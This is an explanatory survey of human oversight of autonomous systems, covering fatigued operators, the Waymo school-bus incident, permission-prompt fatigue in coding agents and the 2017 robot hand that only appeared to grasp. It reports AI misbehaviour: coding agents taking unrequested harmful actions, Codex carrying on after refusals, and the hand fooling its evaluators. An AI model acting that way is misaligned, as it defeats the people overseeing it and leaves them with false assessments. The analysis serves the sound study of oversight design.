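In every row, the actual cost is 3.0 with the alert operator and 19.2 with the tired one, who lets 18 failures through in every 100 attempts. A planner that underestimates the failure rate by more than half therefore chooses the tired operator, whose actual cost is over six times as high.

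Even with the correct failure rate, the planner calculates an advantage of only 1.8 for the alert operator, instead of the real 16.2, because it treats overrides and failures as independent. If the alert operator's time cost 2 more per attempt, perhaps because other vehicles also needed that operator, the planner would choose the tired one, unless it could hand over the driving entirely at a cost of 10.

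As before, a domain model that includes the hazard could prevent this. Designers could also add an extra penalty for using a tired operator. In the top row of the table, any extra penalty above 1.8 would be enough. Designers would need to know in advance that tired operators are a problem, but that is fairly well known.

The forecast of what happens after a takeover adds little protection here. A tired person presumably drives worse, but the tired operator takes over in only 2% of attempts. To cancel an advantage of 1.8, each takeover would need an expected penalty of 90, almost as bad as a failure. Asking the tired operator for permission doesn't help much either. A rule against supervised driving with a tired operator would work. Mahmud and colleagues mention that constraints on autonomy could depend on the operator's state, but leave this extension to others.

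The contextual system does record evidence of the problem, because it keeps separate override rates for the same manoeuvre under alert and tired operators, 20% and 2% in this case. If the operators' shifts are unrelated to how difficult the obstructions are, the car can't have caused that difference. Either the alert operator interferes too much or the tired one misses failures, and a designer who noticed the gap could find out which by checking a sample of the attempts. If each operator supervised half of the attempts, the original system would combine the two rates into one of about 11%, which would hide the difference.

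Neither of the paper's simulations includes supervised driving with overrides, so they don't show whether the planner would behave this way. The delivery simulation does contain a similar incentive. It penalizes the use of a local operator's time according to how busy the fleet is, but has no such penalty for a remote operator, who judges requests less consistently when the connection is unstable.

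### Judging operators by their results

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the system can't observe the operator's condition. Its planner decides at each step whether a person or an automatic controller should operate a machine. The planner estimates the probability that the person is tired and updates the estimate based on how the task turns out, without using approvals or overrides.

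Their main example is also a camera drone. An alert human takes a good photo 90% of the time, a tired one 30%, and the automatic controller 60%. Suppose the planner initially assigns equal probability to the human being alert or tired. The expected success rate with the human in charge is then 60%, the same as the automatic controller's. If the human takes a bad photo, the probability of tiredness rises from 50% to 87.5% and the human's expected success rate falls below 38%, so the planner switches to the automatic controller. After a good photo, the probability of tiredness would instead fall to 25%, and the planner would leave the human in charge.

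In simulation, this planner used less fuel than one that assumed the human tires after a fixed number of tasks. The gap was large when both planners expected people to last about seven tasks but the simulated human tired sooner. The fixed-schedule planner kept giving the controls to the human despite the failures, while this planner detected them and stopped doing so.

The method can also estimate skill. In a test using the video game *Angry Birds*, one of two computer programs, one good at the game and one bad, stood in for the human partner, and the planner didn't know which. The planner hit more targets than one that relied on the average player, except when nearly all the partners were of one kind, which left little to find out.

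A tired operator can't gain an advantage by being lenient in this system, because the planner counts good photos rather than objections. However, it ignores how much human time it uses. When Mahmud and colleagues ran a version of it in their own drone simulation, it had the best photography score, 286, but used about seven times as much human help as the contextual system. It also works out the robot's best route before considering who might help, so on the icy road it can reach the better destination only by handing over to the expert early, which takes more of the expert's time than necessary.

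*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several robots that share one human operator. Each robot bids for help based on how much better it expects the operator to do than its own controller. The bid includes a bonus for what the robots would learn about the operator, because otherwise they might never find out how good an unfamiliar operator is. Rosenthal's robot needed random actions for the same reason.

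All this depends on the system being able to detect whether the task succeeded. In the original drone problem, the planner can do this for every photo. In Mahmud and colleagues' version, the drone has to ask its operator whether each photo is good enough. If a tired operator approves a blurred photo, the drone records a success, so a planner that judged operators by their results would again be relying on that operator's approval.

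## The Austin school bus and the timing of questions

Remote operators can also be wrong about things that are easier to see than a blurred photo. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were on. They were, but the worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students.

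The board that investigated the Tempe crash is also investigating this case. Its preliminary account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes these events:

1. The bus, heading west, stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. The Waymo car, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
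3. Three cars passed the bus in the other westbound lane.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
6. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."
7. The Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop signals on and to stay stopped. This happened in daylight and clear weather, so poor visibility probably doesn't explain the answer.

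The account doesn't make clear whether the car sent its question before or after the first three cars went by. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the question, but the board doesn't say so. The traffic could also have misled the agent, since drivers don't usually pass a bus with its stop arms out, but that too is a guess.

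### What is still unknown

The board has not given a probable cause. Its account doesn't say why the agent said no, what the agent's screen showed, how long the answer took or whether Waymo uses such answers to train its software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the board later added a similar incident from March 25 to the investigation. The safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

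An earlier software fault had a similar result but a different cause. Waymo's cars are programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in the autumn of 2025, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. According to the report, Waymo had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, eight weeks before the January incident on East Oltorf Street. In that incident, the car stayed stopped until a human answered its question.

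### A fact and a permission

The agent's "No" answered the car's question about the bus. It wasn't an approval, because the car hadn't proposed an action. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes such answers as data or advice that the car can use or reject. Exchanges at Motional, another self-driving car company, are closer to permission. Motional told Markey that its cars send the agent a proposed plan, which the agent may approve or replace.

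Someone who gives permission makes the decision, and can weigh the danger against the delay. Someone who answers a factual question only provides evidence, and the car still has to decide what to do. Let *q* be the car's estimate, before it asks, of the chance that the signals are on, and let *η* be the agent's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for both answers. After a "No," the chance that the signals are on is

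*q*·(1 − *η*) / (*q*·(1 − *η*) + (1 − *q*)·*η*)

Suppose the car starts out 80% sure that the signals are on:

| Agent's accuracy | Chance that the signals are on after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

If wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the car should go only when this chance is below about 1%, so it should wait in all three rows. A car that initially put the chance at only 20% could reasonably go after a "No" from the most accurate agent, because the remaining chance would be about 0.25%. A car that treats every "No" as permission goes without calculating the remaining chance. The board doesn't report the Austin car's initial estimate, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the car gave the answer too much weight.

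Companies say the car's ability to reject advice is a safeguard. Waymo's letter links to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that every company it questioned gave a similar assurance, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on that assurance. The safeguard probably works better for the cyclist than for the bus. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but if it asks about the bus's signals because it can't read them, it has little to check the answer against.

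A factual answer is easier to grade than a permission, because a factual answer can be plainly wrong, while a supervisor may refuse a safe action for a good reason. This school bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so there was a record of the signals that didn't depend on the agent.

### A mistake that looks like a success

What a learning system would make of the incident depends on what its designers chose to log:

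| The log records | Entry for January 12 |
|---|---|
| How the request ended | Cleared to proceed |
| Whether the car got moving again | Yes |
| Whether it crashed | No |
| Whether the agent's answer was true | No |
| Whether the manoeuvre was legal | No |

A learner that stored only the first three entries would count the incident as a success. If it trained on that success, it could become more willing to pass a bus like this one, and perhaps stop asking.

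The share of bad examples can be much higher than the agents' error rate. Suppose cars ask about 100 buses, 80 of which have their signals on, and agents are right 95% of the time. The agents correctly clear cars to pass 19 of the 20 buses with signals off, and mistakenly clear them to pass four of the 80 with signals on. Four of the 23 clearances are then wrong, or 17%, compared with 5% of all answers.

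Motional learns from some of these exchanges. It says in its letter that human-reviewed plans, combined with data from the car, can become "high-confidence training data" that reduces the need for help. This is a sensible way to use a careful reviewer's work, and Motional reports no crash or near miss to which its remote agents contributed. But if a reviewer approved a bad plan and the car got through anyway, a label based on the review would be wrong, and treating that label as high-confidence would make the error worse.

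### Answers about a scene that has changed

Even a correct answer can be out of date when it reaches the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay between car and agent of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office worries about such delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research has established what delay would be dangerous for remote advice.

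When a human gives the car advice, their thinking time matters more than the network delay. Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds." At the 35 mph speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car travels about 15 feet during a 0.3-second round trip over the network, and more than 250 feet further if the agent then takes five seconds to answer. By then, a pedestrian may have stepped into the road, or a bus may have folded its stop arms and left.

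An outdated view doesn't seem to explain the agent's answer in Austin. The bus's stop arms were already out when the car stopped and still out when it drove on, so "No" was apparently wrong throughout. The agent was in Michigan, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres didn't apply.

Waymo's cars keep monitoring the road while they wait for an agent's answer. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a change in the surroundings may solve the problem or alter what the car should do. Agents can also rewind the video to understand how a scene developed. This adds another way to match an answer to the wrong moment, since the agent may be describing what happened ten seconds ago. A learner would need to store each answer with the moment the agent was looking at. If it paired the answer with the scene when the answer arrived, it could learn that a bus with its stop arms folded has active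 signals.

Waymo also says in its letter that the cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. This makes the service less dependent on fast replies, but the requests that agents answer are a selected sample. They probably come disproportionately from scenes that stayed confusing, so an agent's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to the requests that the cars resolved themselves.

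Requests can also arrive all at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that at about 5 p.m. the number of these requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

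Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point, and they logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that many of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Still, the blackout delayed answers when many cars needed them, because one event had confused them all. A system that had learned how quickly its agents usually answer would have been badly wrong that evening. (It would also have needed a rule for questions that got no answer, the problem of the office robots.)

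### Too little time to look

Waymo's remote agents work from a common pool. An agent takes a request from whichever car needs help, answers it and returns to the pool, so they have to understand a scene that they were not watching a moment earlier.

Drivers face a similar task when a self-driving car tells them to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to resume control in ordinary motorway traffic. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been busy with another task. Some may not have hurried, because there was no emergency.

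Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds decided sooner, but their reactions were generally worse. So when a robot learns from its supervisor, a quick answer is not necessarily a confident one. If the robot asks too late, it may learn from answers given by people who didn't have time to look.

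For some decisions there is no good moment to ask for approval, so Basich and colleagues left advance approval out of their overtaking simulation. The car in Austin, however, had already stopped and could safely wait for the bus to leave, so there was little to gain from a hurried answer.

Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long agents take to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car may be blocking a lane. But if agents' targets reward speed and the log doesn't reliably show their mistakes, agents will have an incentive to guess quickly rather than look again. Neither company has published figures showing whether this happens.

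### Interruptions and wording

A robot that interrupts someone's work may get a careless answer or none, but it can try to choose a better moment. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) built a mobile robot that estimated whether a person was free before approaching them. Participants kept up their own work despite the interruptions, and the robot did its task better when it took their availability into account.

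This problem affects Waymo's agents less than it affects office workers, because answering questions is their job. They can log out when they need a break, and the system then sends their requests to others. A car stopped in traffic can't wait for a convenient moment, so a fleet has to keep enough people free to answer.

The wording of a question can matter as well. The car in Austin asked whether this was "a school bus with active signals," which is really two questions. An agent might say no because the vehicle doesn't look like a school bus, or because its lights seem to be off. The single word "No" doesn't distinguish between them, and it doesn't reveal whether the agent looked for the stop arms at all. Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would have taken longer, but the agent would have had to look at each. An answer such as "can't tell" would also give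 an uncertain agent a way to keep the car waiting. (The board hasn't said whether the agent had one.)

Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards Maximizing the Accuracy of Human-Labeled Sensor Data*, tested how software should ask people to classify data. They varied features such as how much context a question gave, whether it mentioned the software's uncertainty and whether it included the software's guess. Some combinations led to very accurate answers, and mostly the same combinations worked whether people were classifying their own data or a stranger's.

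When a robot asks a question to check whether it is right, including its guess is risky because people may drop a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, as some of the pathologists did. Asking "This bus is inactive, correct?" may get more accurate answers if the robot's guesses are good. But when the guess is wrong, the agent becomes more likely to agree with it, just when an objection would be most useful. A designer could have the robot ask for the agent's own reading first and show the guess afterwards, which would also record how often the two disagreed.

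### Feedback credited to the wrong action

When people rate a robot continuously while it moves, a delay of a fraction of a second can cause errors, because the robot is already doing something else by the time the trainer presses the button. COACH, the algorithm that came out of the virtual dog experiment, corrects for this with a fixed delay *d*, crediting feedback that arrives at step *t* to the action at step *t* − *d*.

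The designers of COACH set the delay *d* to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted the algorithm to the video game Minecraft, where a delay of one step, just over a second, worked for their trainers. They note that the right value depends on the trainer and the task.

If a trainer takes 0.5 seconds to react but the robot is set to assume 0.2, the feedback is applied to the wrong action. COACH's steps last a thirtieth of a second, so that action comes nine steps after the one the trainer meant. If the robot was heading for a wall and has just turned away, the punishment meant for the approach is applied to the turn. If the trainer is always this slow, the feedback always shifts towards later actions, and more feedback won't correct the error. With longer steps, the feedback shifts by fewer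 steps. In the Minecraft version, the same 0.3-second error would shift it by one step at most.

Both algorithms also spread each piece of feedback over several recent actions. They do this with an *eligibility trace*, a running total *e* of the changes that would make recent actions more likely:

*e* ← *λ*·*e* + ∇ log *π*(*s*, *a*)

At each step, the trace multiplies the old total by *λ*, a number less than 1, and adds the latest action at full strength. With *λ* at 0.9, an action nine steps back keeps about 39% of its original weight. This reduces the effect of a timing error but doesn't remove it, because the approach to the wall would receive some of the punishment, while the turn and everything in between would receive more.

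Arumugam and colleagues also made their agent easier to judge by having it always choose the action it rated highest, because a trainer would have found a random mixture of actions hard to follow. Their agents learned tasks in 10 to 15 minutes of interaction, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the delay setting from the rest of the algorithm.

Feedback that identifies the action it refers to can arrive much later than a trainer's button press and still do less damage, because a press that comes half a second late doesn't show which action the trainer meant. In the earlier school bus fault, the first known incident was on September 22, 2025, and Waymo began installing the correction on November 5, more than six weeks later. Its engineers could still trace the behaviour to a particular software release.

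### What the companies changed

According to Waymo's letter, agents who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and need retraining before they return to work. May Mobility, another self-driving company, turns mishandled requests into training simulations. Both measures could reduce wrong answers, but the letters give no error rates from before or after. An outside audit in 2025 confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed an industry standard, but compliance doesn't show how often its agents are right.

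After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden surges in questions about dark traffic lights. It also created a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and send fewer requests. Its filing doesn't include how many requests this saves. The second change seems more useful, because marking an area once can replace hundreds of separate answers.

The best way to avoid a badly timed question may be to build a car that can handle the situation without asking. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because of better lane changing and avoidance. These are shares of the total, so they don't show how much the number of requests fell. All seven companies that Markey questioned declined to say how often their vehicles ask for help.

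The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem, but Waymo refused. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the software correction had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, so the problem persisted. The correction may still have had some effect, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and almost a year has passed since then.

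## Permission prompts in coding agents

A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Unless the user has changed the settings, the agent shows a command and waits for a yes or no before running it. Unlike Waymo's remote agents, whose job is to answer a machine's questions, users get these questions in the middle of their own work. Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions every day.

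Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference doesn't show that users became more lenient. The 97% also leaves out actions that run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

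Both articles promote auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, judges risky actions. Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The company therefore has an interest in showing that human approval works badly, though it also has data that nobody else has.

### What 97% could mean

Perhaps nearly all the commands were fine. Users may also have stopped reading them, or they may have moved from checking each step to watching the agent and interrupting it when something goes wrong. The approval rate fits all of these, but other measurements could separate them:

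| If users mostly... | Time per decision | Planted dangerous command | Later reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prompts, and the commands were fine | Long enough to read | Refused | Rare |
| Stopped reading | Very short | Approved | As common as bad commands |
| Watch and interrupt instead | Very short | Approved, then stopped | Soon after the action |

The best evidence that the commands were fine comes from OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act outside its *sandbox*, the restricted area where it can work freely. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a set of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. In a separate test, it caught about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Even if it also missed one in ten of the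 bad requests that staff had approved, only about 1% of the staff's approvals would have been bad.

The staff may not have read the requests. If 99 commands in 100 were harmless, the staff had little reason to read them, just as the operator in Tempe had little reason to watch the road.

Many users admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

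Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest.

Reading a permission prompt may not tell users much about what a command will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) takes this example from a collection of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and switched-off prompts played a part in 80.

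### The planted command

Anthropic measured directly how often people approve something they shouldn't. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

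In the approval identity, *f* was 0.86. It also seemed to rise with the number of prompts. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much. However, testers who click through without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless people may be overrepresented in the late results. Anthropic doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

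The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Developers guarding their own files may be more careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But developers' catch rate would have to be much higher than the testers' for approvals to be a good safeguard.

The result also shows that an approval rate provides little information about the agent. Suppose users refuse 3% of safe commands and, like the testers, 13.6% of dangerous ones. An agent that never proposes a dangerous command would then have an approval rate of 97%, while an agent for which one command in ten is dangerous would have a rate of 95.9%.

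People can do much better than the testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 of the assistant's actions. They approved 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it, such as reading private messages. They spent a total of 142 seconds on these decisions, or about eight seconds each, enough time to read a sentence and think about it.

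This test is much easier than reviewing prompts during a day of programming. The prompts were in plain language, there were only 18, and the participants had no other work to do. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy for the assistant to do. I am not aware of any comparable decision times for developers at work, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports them.

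Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. A second group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Selection could explain part of the higher approval rate, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action were not asked about it. But 60% of all out-of-scope actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the first, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

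### What happened after the approvals

Developers reverse a lot of what agents produce. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' *commits*, the saved versions of a project. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%.

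These developers were clearly paying attention to the results. But throwing code away doesn't show that allowing the edit was a mistake, since a developer may let an agent try something just to see how it looks. Another of Anthropic's figures also has more than one possible explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic infers from this difference that people scrutinize plans more, which is plausible, but people also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command that lists files.

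Anthropic also looked for later harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. So manual approval doesn't prevent all serious harm. The evidence for a difference between the modes is weaker, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags minor problems more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage.

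### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

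Anthropic interprets experienced users' greater use of automatic approval as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, so they have little need to interrupt it. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, automatic approval is a reasonable way to use one's attention, and a log that contained only approvals would leave out most of the supervision.

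I find this a convincing description of many users, but it doesn't show that they catch as many problems as before. Some of the rise in interruptions is inevitable, because people who have given up the chance to refuse a step can only interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

The reasons people interrupt an agent also matter. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Stopping an agent a minute late does little harm if it is building the wrong feature, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before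 anyone has read it.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review when the agent asked for permission, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

People who watch an agent work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often in ways that would not have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

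The evidence suggests that most commands are harmless, that many people approve them without reading, and that experienced users focus on keeping the agent on course. An experienced user's approval therefore provides very little information about the command.

### How a click becomes a rule

Unread approvals do more damage when they also decide what the agent may do next. In the simplest case, the user clicks a button that approves later actions too. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. In Claude Code, 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

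The rules can be far broader than the request that prompted them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python command can run any program, this is close to allowing everything. But users have few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

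Some agents widen their own permissions by learning from approvals, much as a competence-aware system does. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and Hedwig describes it with 13 numbers, including the size of the change, its riskiness and how often the developer approved or denied similar actions.
2. A statistical model turns these numbers into a score.
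3. Above 0.90, the action goes ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead with a note for later. Below 0.20, Hedwig asks the developer.
4. The developer's answer updates the model, so approvals make similar questions less likely.

Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins if their overall approval rate reaches 90%. The average Claude Code user's rate is well above that. At the refusal rates from the earlier example, 3% for safe commands and 13.6% for dangerous ones, an agent would have a 91.7% approval rate even if half its commands were dangerous. People would surely become warier of an agent that bad, but an agent could propose many dangerous commands and still reach the threshold. Once Hedwig stops asking for approval, it also stops collecting the refusals that could correct it, as the car in Amherst did after it was allowed to drive unsupervised.

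To guard against this, Hedwig lets developers set hard limits that approvals never loosen, and withdraw trust from one part of a project. It also records how carefully they review changes, and runs the project's tests on approved changes. In a small trial with artificial histories, Hedwig still asked permission for four of 11 operations for a permissive developer, compared with six for a cautious one. Shukla and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users, whose approvals may be less deliberate than the artificial ones.

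An automatic reviewer can make a similar mistake without any learning. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented, for instance because of their earlier approval of a similar action. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

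### Actions that can't be undone

Careless approval often does little harm in programming because most edits can be undone with *version control*, software that stores earlier versions of files. Anthropic's auto mode relies on this and lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* cites an Anthropic estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible.

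Real sessions show a similar pattern. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. About 90% led to extra work and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. The count leaves out harm that no developer noticed, and the model that graded severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. Still, approving ordinary edits quickly and checking the result afterwards can be sensible.

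Physical robots can rarely be supervised this way. A delivery robot that pushes on a pull door can back off and try another route, but a car that pulls out in front of a truck can't. Interrupting works only if the person can act before the harm is done, and the operator in Tempe acted too late. Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account, and a robot that used its method would need to. Otherwise, a hundred approvals for opening doors could count towards permission for a much more dangerous action.

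A delivery robot stays put after a refusal, but a coding agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

The habit of approving requests without reading them probably carries over to robot operators. A remote operator who clears hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, has as little reason to read each one as a developer does. A developer who misses a mistake can still find it later in the version history, but an operator has no such record of what a robot has changed in a building.

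## The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

In 2017, people judged a simulated robot hand for OpenAI that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Paying attention helped these judges less than it might have helped a developer who approved a harmful command without reading it.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a short animation of the simulated hand only appearing to grasp an object. The post accompanied joint research with DeepMind, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes in full. The researchers wanted to train robots for tasks that people can recognise but find hard to define, such as a backflip.

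### From judgements to a reward model

The training repeats a cycle:

1. The *policy*, the program that chooses the robot's movements, acts in a simulation.
2. A person watches two clips of the results, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal, or say that they can't compare them, in which case the method discards the pair.
3. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip people prefer.
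4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with the formula

*P*(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If people prefer one clip to another 90% of the time, the scores that fit best differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If they choose each clip half the time, the scores are equal.

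The method needs little human time. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's attention, while the simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience. On some tasks, the robots did better with human feedback than with the task's built-in reward.

Suppose evaluators prefer a real grasp to an obvious miss 90% of the time, and can't tell a real grasp from the hand's pose in front of the camera. If a miss scores 0, the grasp and the pose both score 2.2. Early in training, the hand might manage a grasp in 30% of its attempts and the pose in 90%. Trying to grasp then scores 0.66 on average and posing scores 1.98, so training moves the hand towards the pose because it looks as good as a grasp and is easier to achieve.

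Christiano and colleagues built in two protections, but neither covers this case. They assume people answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for occasional mistakes, but a misleading camera angle pushes every evaluator's answers in the same direction. They also keep collecting comparisons during training. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to some odd movement, the policy produces more of it, people judge it worse, and the score falls. With the hand, the reward model correctly predicted what people would say, so new comparisons would only have confirmed the score.

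### Failures that move out of sight

The supervisors in the Tempe crash and the coding studies missed failures because they weren't looking closely, but their inattention didn't change what the machine did. Training on human judgements can change which failures occur, even if the evaluators stay as careful as before.

Unlike an approval, these judgements come after the action. The approval identity still applies if *t* and *f* stand for the chances that an evaluator accepts a success and a failure. In a hypothetical example, evaluators accept every real grasp, 5% of visible failures and 95% of failures that the hand hides:

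| Per 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real grasps | 30 | 30 |
| Visible failures | 65 | 10 |
| Hidden failures | 5 | 60 |
| Attempts accepted | 38 | 87.5 |
| Share of failures accepted, *f* | 11% | 82% |

The hand is no better at grasping, yet evaluators accept more than twice as many attempts. A designer who had carefully measured *f* before training, and who solved the identity with that old value of 11%, would estimate a success rate of 86% when the true rate is 30%.

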